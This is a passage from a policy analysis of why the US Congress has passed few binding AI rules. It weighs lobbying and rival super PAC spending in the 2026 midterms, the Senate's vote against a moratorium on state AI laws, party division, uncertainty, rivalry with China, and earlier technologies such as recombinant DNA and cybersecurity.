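Heavy lobbying spending has also failed to produce results. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce spent $17.96 million on lobbying in the last quarter of 2025, and the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, spent $9.93 million. Legis1 names both as vocal supporters of federal preemption of state AI laws. That quarter, congressional negotiators left preemption out of the defense bill.

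Interviews give some idea of the lobbying that spending reports leave out. Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described agenda-setting, or shaping the problems and solutions that officials consider. Thirteen described direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. These counts indicate which channels experts worry about, but they don't measure how often any of them changed a law.

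In *Governance at a Crossroads*, Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues (2025) interviewed industry leaders, members of Congress and congressional staff, and analyzed 150 AI bills. They found emerging areas of agreement between policymakers and companies, and they recommend that government and industry set standards together, with private firms auditing compliance. Carvão is a former IBM executive, and many technology companies could accept this recommendation. Hall and Deardorff would expect this kind of agreement between lobbyists and their allies, but it is hard to tell from interviews whether the legislators held those views before lobbyists contacted them.

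### Rival AI money in the 2026 midterms

AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates or coordinate with them. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

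The money came from two networks with opposed aims. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national framework that overrides state laws. Its largest donors are OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife, and the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First, the network tied to Public First Action, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

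Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* tracks the first network's spending. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* covers the second network's Democratic arm, and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* covers its Republican arm. The primary results come from a July article that Rep. Lieu's office reposted.

| | Leading the Future | Public First | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending for or against candidates, early December 2026 | $37.6 million | $26.4 million by its two party arms | Citation Needed; Transformer |
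| Largest single target | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $15.0 million for Alex Bores | Citation Needed; Transformer |
| Primary results of backed candidates, July 2026 | 25 won, 1 lost, 2 pending | 10 won, 1 lost | Rep. Lieu's office |

The table leaves out some of the money. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an Intercept analysis summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Both networks also have nonprofit arms that don't have to name their donors.

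Two networks that want opposite policies each won more than 90% of their decided primaries. They can't both have been winning the argument over AI regulation, so their win rates are most likely due mainly to which candidates they backed. Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group, found that Leading the Future copied the strategy of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network. Fairshake spends heavily in the primaries of whichever party is likely to win the seat, often on candidates who are already ahead.

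Backing favorites inflated Fairshake's win rate. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates its races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Its win rate was 91% overall (84 of 92) and 56% in competitive races, which is about what tossing a coin would produce.

Leading the Future did no better in competitive races. It spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Its largest spending in a competitive race was for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost after two of its committees spent $4.8 million supporting her. Public First's candidates had mixed results. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, lists a Colorado Republican who lost his seat after the network spent $600,000 against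 him. In Alabama, a Republican won his primary after the network spent $960,000 to help him, then lost in November. Democrats did well across the country, so neither result is much evidence about the politics of AI.

The Bores race drew the most money. Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, was running in a Democratic congressional primary. Groups that favored AI safety rules spent $19 million on the race, against $8 million from Leading the Future, according to Fortune (2026). Bores lost despite this advantage, which suggests that money did not decide the race. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future's success against Bores was not clearly a defeat for that position.

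A super PAC can also gain influence without changing an election result. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, told Fortune that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Those who push for AI rules without the industry's input can expect attacks, but Public First offers them support. A super PAC's win rate does not count legislators who drop a bill for fear of an expensive primary or write one in hope of support.

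It is hard to know whether the signal worked. Bores later told The Intercept, according to Bot Mutiny, that the money had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue. Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First, called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory" in an article reposted by Encode, an AI policy advocacy group. He credited his side's pressure with making OpenAI distance itself from Leading the Future. Both men have an interest in that reading. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, does not share it, but he said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. A better test would be whether the members each network supported sponsor and vote on AI bills differently from similar members after January 2027.

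### The 99 to 1 vote against a moratorium

The claim that industry money decides AI legislation fits the events of July 2025 least well. In May, the House had passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Several of the largest technology companies and major AI investors wanted such a moratorium. Budget rules let the Senate pass the bill by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Cruz, the committee chair, supported the moratorium and had rewritten it to tie compliance to federal broadband money.

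On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from the federal budget bill. Opponents had already organized, and many of them held office. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had signed a letter against the House version. About 260 state legislators, from every state, sent another, and 17 Republican governors asked Congress to drop the provision. Child-safety groups, labor unions, musicians and populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon also opposed it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against it in the *New York Times*.

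Olson and Wilson help explain the speed of this response. The moratorium looked like client politics because it would have benefited a few companies while spreading the burden over the public. But it would also have taken power over a whole field of law from state officials. They are few, they know each other through national associations, and they can call their senators. The public did not have to organize from nothing because people with their own reasons to object had already organized.

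The moratorium also threatened laws that voters could easily understand. Senator Blackburn worried about Tennessee's protections for musicians' voices and for children online. She negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some of these laws, but withdrew her support after critics argued that the exemptions were too weak. Her amendment to strip the moratorium then passed almost unanimously.

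The margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. A few days earlier, the outcome had been uncertain. A determined minority of Republicans, together with the Democrats, could deny the moratorium a majority. Once the compromise had collapsed, supporters had nothing to gain from a recorded vote for a losing and unpopular provision, so nearly everyone else, even Cruz, voted to remove it.

The states were mostly defending the power to pass future laws. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for a conservative family-policy institute, Hayden (2026) examined 276 AI-related state laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found that 33, or 12%, contained rules specifically for developers or deployers of AI. Those 33 came from only 12 states.

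The companies lost when they tried to change the law, which is consistent with Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that the status quo is easier to defend than to change. The moratorium would have stopped states from regulating AI, and safety mandates would require the federal government to regulate what it mostly leaves alone. Both have failed so far, although AI companies mostly supported the moratorium and many opposed the mandates. Industry probably has influence in both cases, but it has been much more effective at blocking changes than at winning them.

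### Companies that ask for rules

Some AI companies ask Congress to regulate them, although Olson's theory treats an industry as a group with a shared interest. They may want one federal rule in place of many state ones, or a mild law before an accident leads to a severe one. A rule can also burden small competitors more than large companies. And a developer that spends heavily on safety may want a law that makes its rivals do the same, so that it doesn't lose business by being careful. A company can have several of these motives at once, so it is more useful to look at the terms it proposes than to try to identify its motive.

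On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require outside evaluators who examined models to have a license. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws.

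Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Their criticism of the blocking power is substantial, because evidence of an *imminent* catastrophe may come too late to be useful, and a government that must prove its case in court before acting will rarely act. A defender could reply that the high bar protects companies from arbitrary or political decisions, which are a reasonable fear when a single official can otherwise stop a product worth billions of dollars. The draft was also consistent with Anthropic's earlier objection to the injunction power in the Cruz and Klobuchar bill. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would be rewritten.

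A month before the draft appeared, *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) argued that industry doesn't need to capture such rules because it originated them. A company's authorship of a rule is a fair reason for suspicion, but it doesn't settle whether the rule is good. Legislators often ask affected companies for text, and a company may know better than anyone which tests are feasible. The critics' comparison with the stronger bill is more informative because it shows which duties and powers the company left out.

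Circulating a draft bill is almost a pure example of Hall and Deardorff's subsidy, because it saves a willing sponsor months of work but does nothing to persuade an unwilling one. It also gives negotiators a starting point, and if the draft is mild, any stricter clause can look like a new demand. The industry is also divided. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political spending, as saying that the election fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". A legislator who wants a mandate can now find a large developer to support some version of it, but that developer will also have a say in how strict it is.

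### Broad support, uncertain votes

Most Americans tell pollsters they want more regulation of AI. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that in August 2024, 58% were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% were more concerned that it would go too far.

Gallup's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (2025) reports that 80% of respondents chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, while 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules. Large majorities of both parties' supporters chose the rules.

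The wording limits what either result shows. Gallup combined AI safety with data security, so a person who worries only about leaked medical records would choose the same answer as one who worries about catastrophic misuse. Neither question mentioned a specific duty, such as testing before release, or who would enforce it. Above all, neither asked whether people would vote against a candidate who disagreed with them. Politicians who oppose a rule that four in five voters favor can still keep their seats if those voters all care more about prices or immigration.

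By late 2026, campaigns were treating the technology industry as an issue that could move votes. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found ads about tech accountability in 136 races for federal office or governor. It counted only two ads mentioning Big Tech from Democrats and their allies between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the large technology companies, infers from this spending that the message works, because campaigns test their ads before paying to run them. The spending is decent evidence of what strategists believed, but it can't show that the ads changed how anyone voted.

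Most of the ads were also about issues other than AI's dangers. The most common theme linked technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Stan reported that in November voters sided against AI data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. A rule on testing models does nothing for a voter who fears a higher electricity bill, and a candidate can oppose a data center without taking a position on frontier AI. On Culpepper's account, companies should expect to lose influence over where they build, which the public now follows closely. They may keep most of their influence over details that few voters will read, such as the definition of a covered model and the standard for blocking a release.

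## How much do uncertainty, party division and rivalry with China explain?

Even without lobbyists or reluctant committee chairs, Congress might find it easier to order studies than to impose mandates. The parties may disagree about regulation, legislators may know too little to write good rules, or they may fear that rules would let China overtake American developers. All three explanations could be true, but each predicts something that the others don't.

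| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Party division | Binding bills split legislators by party and capacity-building bills do not, so mandates pass mainly where Democrats are in control |
| Uncertainty | Legislators regulate once they know more, and until then they leave the details to an expert agency |
| Rivalry with China | Legislators reject rules that slow American developers, accept rules that hold China back, and feel free to regulate uses with no bearing on the race, such as hiring |

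### Party and ideology in state votes

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, tested the party explanation on votes in state legislatures. They began with 181 AI bills that NCSL had listed for 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. They found 32 recorded votes, mainly on final passage. Two coders read each bill and classed it as consumer protection if it aimed to protect the public from misuse of AI or to promote equal opportunity. Most of the other bills concerned economic growth, including a 2020 Utah act that brought universities and companies together to work on AI.

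Parinandi and colleagues then estimated how much a legislator's party and ideology changed the chance of a yes vote, after allowing for committee membership, economic conditions and differences between states. The ideology score runs from about −3 (most liberal) to 3 (most conservative). The table gives their estimates in percentage points.

| Type of bill | Individual votes | Republican compared with Democrat | One point more conservative |
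|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | 1,710 | −15.8 | −8.5 |
| Other | 1,293 | +1.8 (not significant) | −1.7 (not significant) |
| All | 3,003 | −5.0 | −7.4 |

Party and ideology clearly predicted votes on consumer protection bills but not on the rest, as the party explanation requires. (The article's count of "over 1,700 votes" matches the consumer protection group alone.) The gap between the parties was modest, though. A Democrat had a 99.8% predicted chance of voting yes on a consumer protection bill and a Republican 84%, so Republican floor votes would rarely have defeated these bills. If party division stopped stricter bills, it probably did so earlier, when leaders decided what to schedule, and recorded votes can't show that.

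The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 1,710 votes come from no more than 18 bills. The main result held when the researchers accounted for links between votes on the same bill, but that adjustment doesn't make the bills representative. Of the 33 entries in their list of bills, 12 are from California. Two of the consumer protection bills, Washington's SB 5092 and SB 5693, are state operating budgets. Washington has 147 legislators, so these two bills could account for up to 294 of the votes, and Republicans have many reasons unrelated to AI to oppose a Democratic budget. The true party gap on AI rules may therefore be smaller than 16 points among bills that reached a vote, though it may be larger among bills that didn't.

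Party was a weaker predictor of which states legislated. States where Democrats controlled the whole government were somewhat more likely to adopt AI laws, but the result was only marginally significant. The legislature's average ideology, the governor's party and the state's vote for Trump didn't predict adoption. States were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high, which Parinandi and colleagues attribute to legislators' fear of seeming to promote a technology that destroys jobs. However, their inflation figure is national and therefore the same for every state in a given year, so its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that changed that year.

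Sponsorship shows a clearer party divide. Of the 260 state AI measures that Brookings counted by June 2025, Democrats had sponsored 173, Republicans 84, and members of both parties only three. Yet Texas, which has a Republican legislature, had passed the most.

### How early agreement gave way

In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff asked why legislators had agreed as often as they did in the same early years. They emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states completed it. Among respondents, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 73% considered its social and ethical risks a major concern, with little difference between the parties.

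Legislators split by party over how to regulate. While 67% of Democrats chose formal government regulation, only 38% of Republicans did, and most Republicans preferred looser oversight. The parties supported research funding similarly, but Republicans were about 31 percentage points less supportive than Democrats of increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI. Party division is therefore likely to hold back some capacity-building laws too, especially those that give agencies staff who can examine a company's model. The party figures are rough because fewer than 2% of legislators responded, and only about 40 of those were Democrats.

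The researchers also followed four state laws through hearings and votes:

- Idaho's 2019 bill on software that courts use to decide whom to release before trial originally required proof that the tools were free of bias. Opponents disputed that there was any bias, and the sponsor cut the bill back to public inspection of how the tools work. It passed unanimously. The bail insurance industry, which loses business when courts release people without bail, helped draft it.
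- Illinois in 2019 required employers to notify applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to analyze video interviews. The bill had support from both parties. A 2021 amendment made employers that relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person report applicants' race and ethnicity. It had no enforcement provisions, but a small group of Republicans in each chamber opposed it.
- Colorado's 2021 law on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations testified against it or asked for major changes, and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it.
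- Colorado's 2022 law on facial recognition paused new purchases by police and public schools. It was strict, but some Republicans voted for it. All six academics who gave evidence supported it, and only two witnesses testified in opposition.

Jacobson and colleagues describe some of the early agreement as "pseudo-consensus". Republicans could accept a notice requirement because it implicitly approved the use of AI and might prevent a stricter law, while Democrats could accept it as a first step. Such a law passes easily because each party expects something different to follow, and the agreement breaks down when someone proposes the next law, as in Illinois. This is a good explanation of why consensus laws are mild.

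The cases are weaker evidence that AI steadily became more partisan. In Colorado the party-line vote came first and the bipartisan one a year later, so the subject of the bill seems to have mattered at least as much as the date. All four cases are laws that passed, and the researchers deliberately left out laws that only create task forces. Parinandi and colleagues do find that party differences on AI votes started low, grew faster than those on other subjects, and exceeded the average by 2022. But that estimate covers only four years and is barely significant.

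### Party positions in Congress

There is better evidence of a change in Congress. The Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), an interview with two researchers, reports Heonuk Ha's finding that Democrats had been more active than Republicans on AI bills and more positive in promoting AI. A year later, in NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, a journalist sorted 256 members by their statements and bills. Nearly 70% of Republicans were generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of Democrats were generally critical, while less than 15% of each party took the opposite view.

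The journalist acknowledged that the sorting was subjective. It was also partly circular, because members who sponsored a bill for stronger safeguards were usually labeled "critical". A Democrat who liked AI and wanted it tested could land in that group. About a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed" after the journalist asked members to check their labels. The figures are best read as measuring how the parties differ on regulation.

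Some of this division seems to follow the president. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that Trump's hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress". Members of Congress still cross party lines. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill. Agreement is more common in the states. WBHM's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* (February 2026) found that legislators in most states wanted to regulate AI, and quoted political scientist David Primo as saying that big technology companies had "scrambled the typical ideological alignments".

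There has been no proper test of whether Democratic control of Congress and the presidency would produce a mandate. Democrats last held the House, the Senate and the presidency in 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only in the final weeks of that period.

### Do legislators know too little to write rules?

In September 2026, Speaker Mike Johnson said he would recall the House to vote on AI regulation "if we had the solution". Basu (2026) reported in *Washington's AI paralysis* that Johnson warned Congress against rushing into rules it did not yet understand and first wanted a summit of the president, congressional leaders and the heads of the major AI companies. In the Niskanen Center interview, Parinandi argued more generally that regulators do better when they can foresee a rule's effects and know what the public wants, and that with AI they have "super incomplete information" about both.

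Many officials say they know too little about AI, but that hasn't made them want to wait to regulate it. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Over the two surveys, 52% said they did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% said they did. Yet support for government regulation rose from 56% to 74% between the surveys, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. State legislators gave a similar answer when Jacobson and colleagues asked whether to regulate now or later. However, favoring regulation in a survey is easier than writing a law, and most of the local officials didn't expect to make decisions about AI soon.

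If lack of knowledge holds legislators back, legislatures with more staff and longer sessions should do more. Langehennig (2025) found some support for this in *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, which counted AI bills in 43 states in 2023 and 2024. The well-resourced legislatures of California, New York and Massachusetts introduced many bills, while those of North Dakota, Kentucky and Idaho introduced one each. But the best-resourced legislatures are also more often Democratic, and Virginia ranked 33rd on resources and fifth on AI bills. Parinandi and colleagues found that a legislature's resources did not predict whether it adopted AI laws. Extra information alone may not change much either. In a 2023 field experiment, Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff emailed state legislators about AI policy and found that a story engaged them about as well as expert information.

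### Why not leave the details to an agency?

Legislators who can't specify a good rule can set a goal and let an agency with experts write the rule, instead of waiting. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran's *Delegating Powers* (1999) compares this choice to a company's decision to make a part itself or buy it from a supplier. Congress saves effort and gains expertise by delegating, but it loses some control, because the agency answers to the president and may have different goals from Congress.

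A simplified version of their model shows the trade-off. Suppose a legislature wants a certain level of strictness on a scale of 0 to 100. Any rule it writes itself will miss that level by an unpredictable amount, typically 20 points. An expert agency can foresee and correct the error, but will aim for its own preferred level. The legislature's loss is the square of the distance between the actual level and the one it wanted.

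1. If the legislature writes the rule, its average loss is 20², or 400.
2. If it delegates to an agency whose preference is 10 points from its own, the loss is 10², or 100, so it should delegate.
3. If the agency's preference is 30 points away, the loss is 900, and the legislature should write the rule itself, errors included.
4. If it does nothing, and current policy is 30 points from what it wants, the loss is 30² + 20², or 1,300.

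Doing nothing is the worst choice here, because the same uncertainty applies to current policy as to a new rule. Uncertainty justifies waiting only if legislators expect to learn something useful soon and would find it hard to correct a mistake. Correcting a mistake can be hard in Congress, where repealing a bad law usually takes 60 Senate votes.

Epstein and O'Halloran tested their theory on 257 major laws from the postwar decades. Congress gave agencies more discretion on technically complex subjects, and less when the president's party did not control Congress. AI is a highly complex technical subject, so uncertainty alone predicts that Congress would have given some agency broad power over it, but the Congressional Research Service found no such law up to May 2025.

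Distrust of the agency that would write the rules is a better explanation. A Democrat who wants strict rules has little reason to let Trump's appointees write them, and a Republican who wants light rules has to consider what the next president's appointees might do. OMB's short-lived memorandum on AI shows how quickly an agency's aims can change. In 2024 the Supreme Court also ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so Congress now has to spell out more of the power it delegates.

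Senator Warner's bill came close to a direct test of the uncertainty explanation. It left the technical standards to a new board, and Senator Cruz objected to the board's authority. In the previous Congress, legislators had also argued over what powers CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, should have. R Street's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), by an analyst at a think tank that favors light regulation, compares that debate to the one over privacy. Members of both parties wanted a federal privacy law, but they disagreed over preemption and liability, and no comprehensive law passed. More expertise would not have settled either dispute. Uncertainty helps explain why Congress orders studies of AI, but not why it has created no regulator.

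### Does the China argument explain weak rules or justify them?

The argument from rivalry is that the country that leads in AI will gain military and economic power, and that strict American rules would give China the lead by slowing American developers but not Chinese ones. Representative Andy Barr of Kentucky told NOTUS that AI was "a China issue" as well as an economic and security one. Basu quotes Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." Some Democrats also worry about losing the lead to China.

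R Street's analyst, who had testified at three recent hearings, judged from a contrast between two Senate hearings that the race with China had become the dominant concern in Congress by mid-2025. At a Judiciary Committee hearing in May 2023, senators and witnesses discussed licensing, audits and a new regulator. Two years later, at a Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race", Cruz and others made beating China a top priority. Different senators led the two hearings, however, which may explain part of the change. Cruz led the 2025 hearing, while Blumenthal and Hawley, who led the 2023 one, both still wanted binding rules in 2026.

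OpenAI's Sam Altman testified at both hearings. In 2023 he urged senators to regulate AI, and in 2025 he said that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". The United States and China were rivals in both years, and R Street suggests that he and other executives were partly responding to the new administration. If so, people used the China argument to justify a position they had taken partly for other reasons. A defender of the China explanation could answer that the race had become closer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came near the best American ones, apparently at a much lower cost.

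The argument is also stronger against some rules than others. Requiring approval before release could delay a model by months, which matters in a race. Reporting a serious incident within 15 days, as California requires, takes a developer almost no time. Rules about hiring software or insurance pricing have little to do with China, yet Congress has not passed those either. Rivalry may better explain what Congress does pass. It gives members of both parties a reason to fund research and military AI, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence based its case for such spending largely on competition with China.

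Chip export controls help test two versions of the argument. Legislators who mainly wanted to spare American technology companies from costly rules would oppose the controls because they reduce chipmakers' sales, while legislators who wanted to stay ahead of China would support them, as many in both parties do. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress told the executive branch to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" and control their export, without listing them itself. Legislators were willing to delegate decisions about poorly understood technology when the aim was to keep it from a rival.

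Support for the chip controls suggests that concern about China is sincere and can lead to binding rules. But it can't show that the same concern stops safety mandates, because the two kinds of rule affect the race differently. Chip controls hurt China as well as American sellers, while testing rules burden only the developers they cover. Rivalry with China also doesn't guarantee that a bill will pass, as the failure of the GAIN AI Act showed.

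A duty on American developers to protect their models from theft would be a better test, since it would burden the companies and make it harder for China to catch up. Someone concerned mainly with the race should support it, unlike someone who simply dislikes regulating AI companies. Warner's bill included security controls, but it covered so much else that Cruz's objection doesn't show what he thought of them.

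## How did Congress treat earlier technologies?

Supporters of research funding and study commissions often argue that binding rules will follow, because a government must understand a technology before regulating it. Doern and Wilson make a general version of this claim, that policy starts with mild instruments and moves toward coercive ones. Five earlier cases provide a rough test of it.

The table shows how many years passed between the first major federal step to promote or study each technology and the first federal mandate meant to protect the public from it. Choosing either date takes some judgment.

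| Technology | Promotion or capacity building | Mandate proposed | Main opponents | Outcome | Years to a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Federal research grants, with safety guidelines from 1976 | Bills of 1977 and 1978 to bind all laboratories | Scientists and universities | No bill reached a floor vote | No statute came |
| Nanotechnology | Research act of 2003 | Reporting rule, proposed in 2015 | Chemical makers, who wanted a narrower rule | Agency issued the rule in 2017 under an older law | 13, but no new statute |
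| Cybersecurity | Research act of 2002, then research and information-sharing laws of 2014 and 2015 | Minimum security standards, 2012 | U.S. Chamber of Commerce and most Senate Republicans | Standards failed; reporting law passed in 2022 | 20 from the 2002 act, 7 from the 2014 laws |
| Nuclear power | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Licensing in the same act, later a separate regulator | The existing agency and its allies in Congress, who resisted separation | Separate regulator created in 1974 | 0 to licensing, 20 to a separate regulator |
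| Drugs | Federal testing under the 1906 food and drug law | Stricter law, proposed in 1933 | Drug makers and advertisers | Evidence of safety required in 1938, of effectiveness in 1962 | 32 to safety, 56 to effectiveness |

### Genetic research without a federal law

Recombinant DNA techniques let researchers combine genetic material from different organisms. In 1973 some of these researchers began to worry that an altered bacterium could spread disease. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, responded in June 1976 with guidelines that set containment levels for different experiments. Johnson (1982) explained to Congress in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that the guidelines bound only federally funded work, though most companies chose to follow them.

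Congress did not pass even a bill to study recombinant DNA research. Senator Edward Kennedy's proposal for a commission on scientific breakthroughs passed the Senate in May 1976 but died in the House, according to *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017). In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson counted 12 bills to regulate the research in the Congress of 1977 and 1978. Some would have licensed laboratories, and one would have fined violators up to $50,000. A later Kennedy bill and a House bill got through committee, but neither reached the floor.

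The opponents were the people who received the research money. In 1978, Chira's *Red Tape and DNA* reported that Harvard and two other universities had formed a group called "Friends of DNA", hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, 137 people at a single scientific conference signed a letter to Congress against Kennedy's bill.

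Harvard would accept a federal law if it overrode stricter local rules. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had halted recombinant DNA research for seven months, and Harvard's scientists complained that rivals elsewhere had overtaken them. Kennedy wanted to let cities set stricter rules than the federal standard. Senate aides told Chira that Kennedy's bill probably could not pass with that provision, so a dispute over preemption divided people who might otherwise have agreed on a mandate.

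Meanwhile, the risk began to seem smaller. Infectious disease specialists thought the weakened laboratory strain used in about 80% of the experiments probably could not cause an epidemic. NIH relaxed its guidelines several times from 1978 and exempted most work with that strain in 1981. Fredrickson, who directed NIH during the dispute, recalled that legislators became less enthusiastic about a statute over the same period.

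This history can support two opposite conclusions. A defender of capacity building could credit research with showing that a harsh law was unnecessary. A critic could say that the scientists escaped regulation by lobbying. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained to Chira that NIH was weakening its rules without scientific criteria. The two explanations are hard to separate because the scientists who lobbied also supplied much of the evidence.

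Some binding rules came from outside Congress. Maryland, New York and several cities passed their own. When NIH revised its guidelines at the end of 1978, the health secretary also asked regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use their existing powers to apply the guidelines to private companies. In 1986 the White House adopted a general policy of relying on existing laws to regulate biotechnology.

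### A nanotechnology act that binds no company

Congress passed a law on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials a few billionths of a meter across, that was almost entirely about capacity building. It passed easily. According to AIP's *Presidents Signs Nanotechnology Bill* (2003), the House approved its version 405 to 19, the Senate passed its own by unanimous consent, and the House accepted the final text by voice vote two days later.

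The text in the Congressional Record authorized about $3.68 billion over four years for research at five agencies. It created a coordination office, an advisory panel drawn mainly from universities and industry, and research centers in "geographically diverse locations". Weingast's model of distributive politics would predict that geographic spread. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the only recipient whose main job is regulation, was to get about $25 million, or less than 1% of the total. The act also ordered studies of ethical and environmental concerns but imposed no duties on companies.

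EPA first asked companies to report on their nanomaterials voluntarily, in a 2008 program that few of them joined. In January 2017 it made reporting compulsory. Arnold & Porter's *EPA Issues Final Rule Requiring Reporting on Nanoscale Substances* (2017) called this the first federal environmental rule to impose reporting requirements specifically on nanoscale materials. Companies had to file a single report of the exposure and safety information they already had, but they did not have to run new tests.

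EPA's power to demand the reports came from the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which Congress passed 27 years before the research act. The older law also made companies notify EPA before they manufactured a new chemical, including a new nanomaterial. The sequence from research to voluntary reporting to compulsory reporting looks like the one that supporters of capacity building describe, but the research gave EPA no legal authority to require reports, though it probably helped the agency decide what to ask for.

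### Ten years from security standards to a reporting law

In 2012 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins proposed a bill to protect power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure from cyberattack. The bill at first set mandatory minimum security standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyber-security measure fails to pass in Senate* (2012). After the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and a group of Republicans objected, the senators made the standards voluntary and offered companies that adopted them protection from lawsuits.

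The Chamber still opposed the bill. Lardner (2012), in *US Senate fails to approve cybersecurity measure*, reported that the Chamber called the voluntary program a "springboard" for federal regulation and warned that it was "only a short hop to a mandatory one". The bill won a majority on August 2, 52 to 46, but needed 60 votes. Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader, complained in the Congressional Record that even a voluntary version had not satisfied the Chamber.

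The Chamber, like the supporters of capacity building, predicted that mild measures lead to binding ones. If companies believe this, they have a reason to fight mild measures too. In practice, they seem to distinguish between kinds of capacity. A program to write security standards, even voluntary ones, produces a text that a later Congress could make compulsory. Companies rarely oppose research grants, which produce no such text.

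Congress then passed the parts that faced little opposition. Laws enacted in December 2014 supported research, federal hiring and a center where government and companies could share information about threats. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from lawsuits for voluntarily sharing such information. In November 2026, three dozen business groups pressed Congress to renew the law before it expired the next month, according to *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026).

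In 2022, Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes the mandate to concerns after two attacks. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, Russian hackers entered federal agencies' networks through a software update. In 2021, a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the East Coast.

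The duty had not taken effect more than four years later. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to write a detailed rule first and missed its October 2025 deadline. In *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, Mascellino (2026) reported that the rule was under White House review in November 2026. At that point, CISA could only encourage most companies to report.

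Of the five cases, cybersecurity best supports the claim. The information-sharing center became part of CISA, so by 2022 Congress had an agency that could receive and use reports. But the 2022 mandate was much narrower than the original 2012 bill. It requires companies to report attacks but sets no minimum standard for preventing them.

### Nuclear companies needed permission from the start

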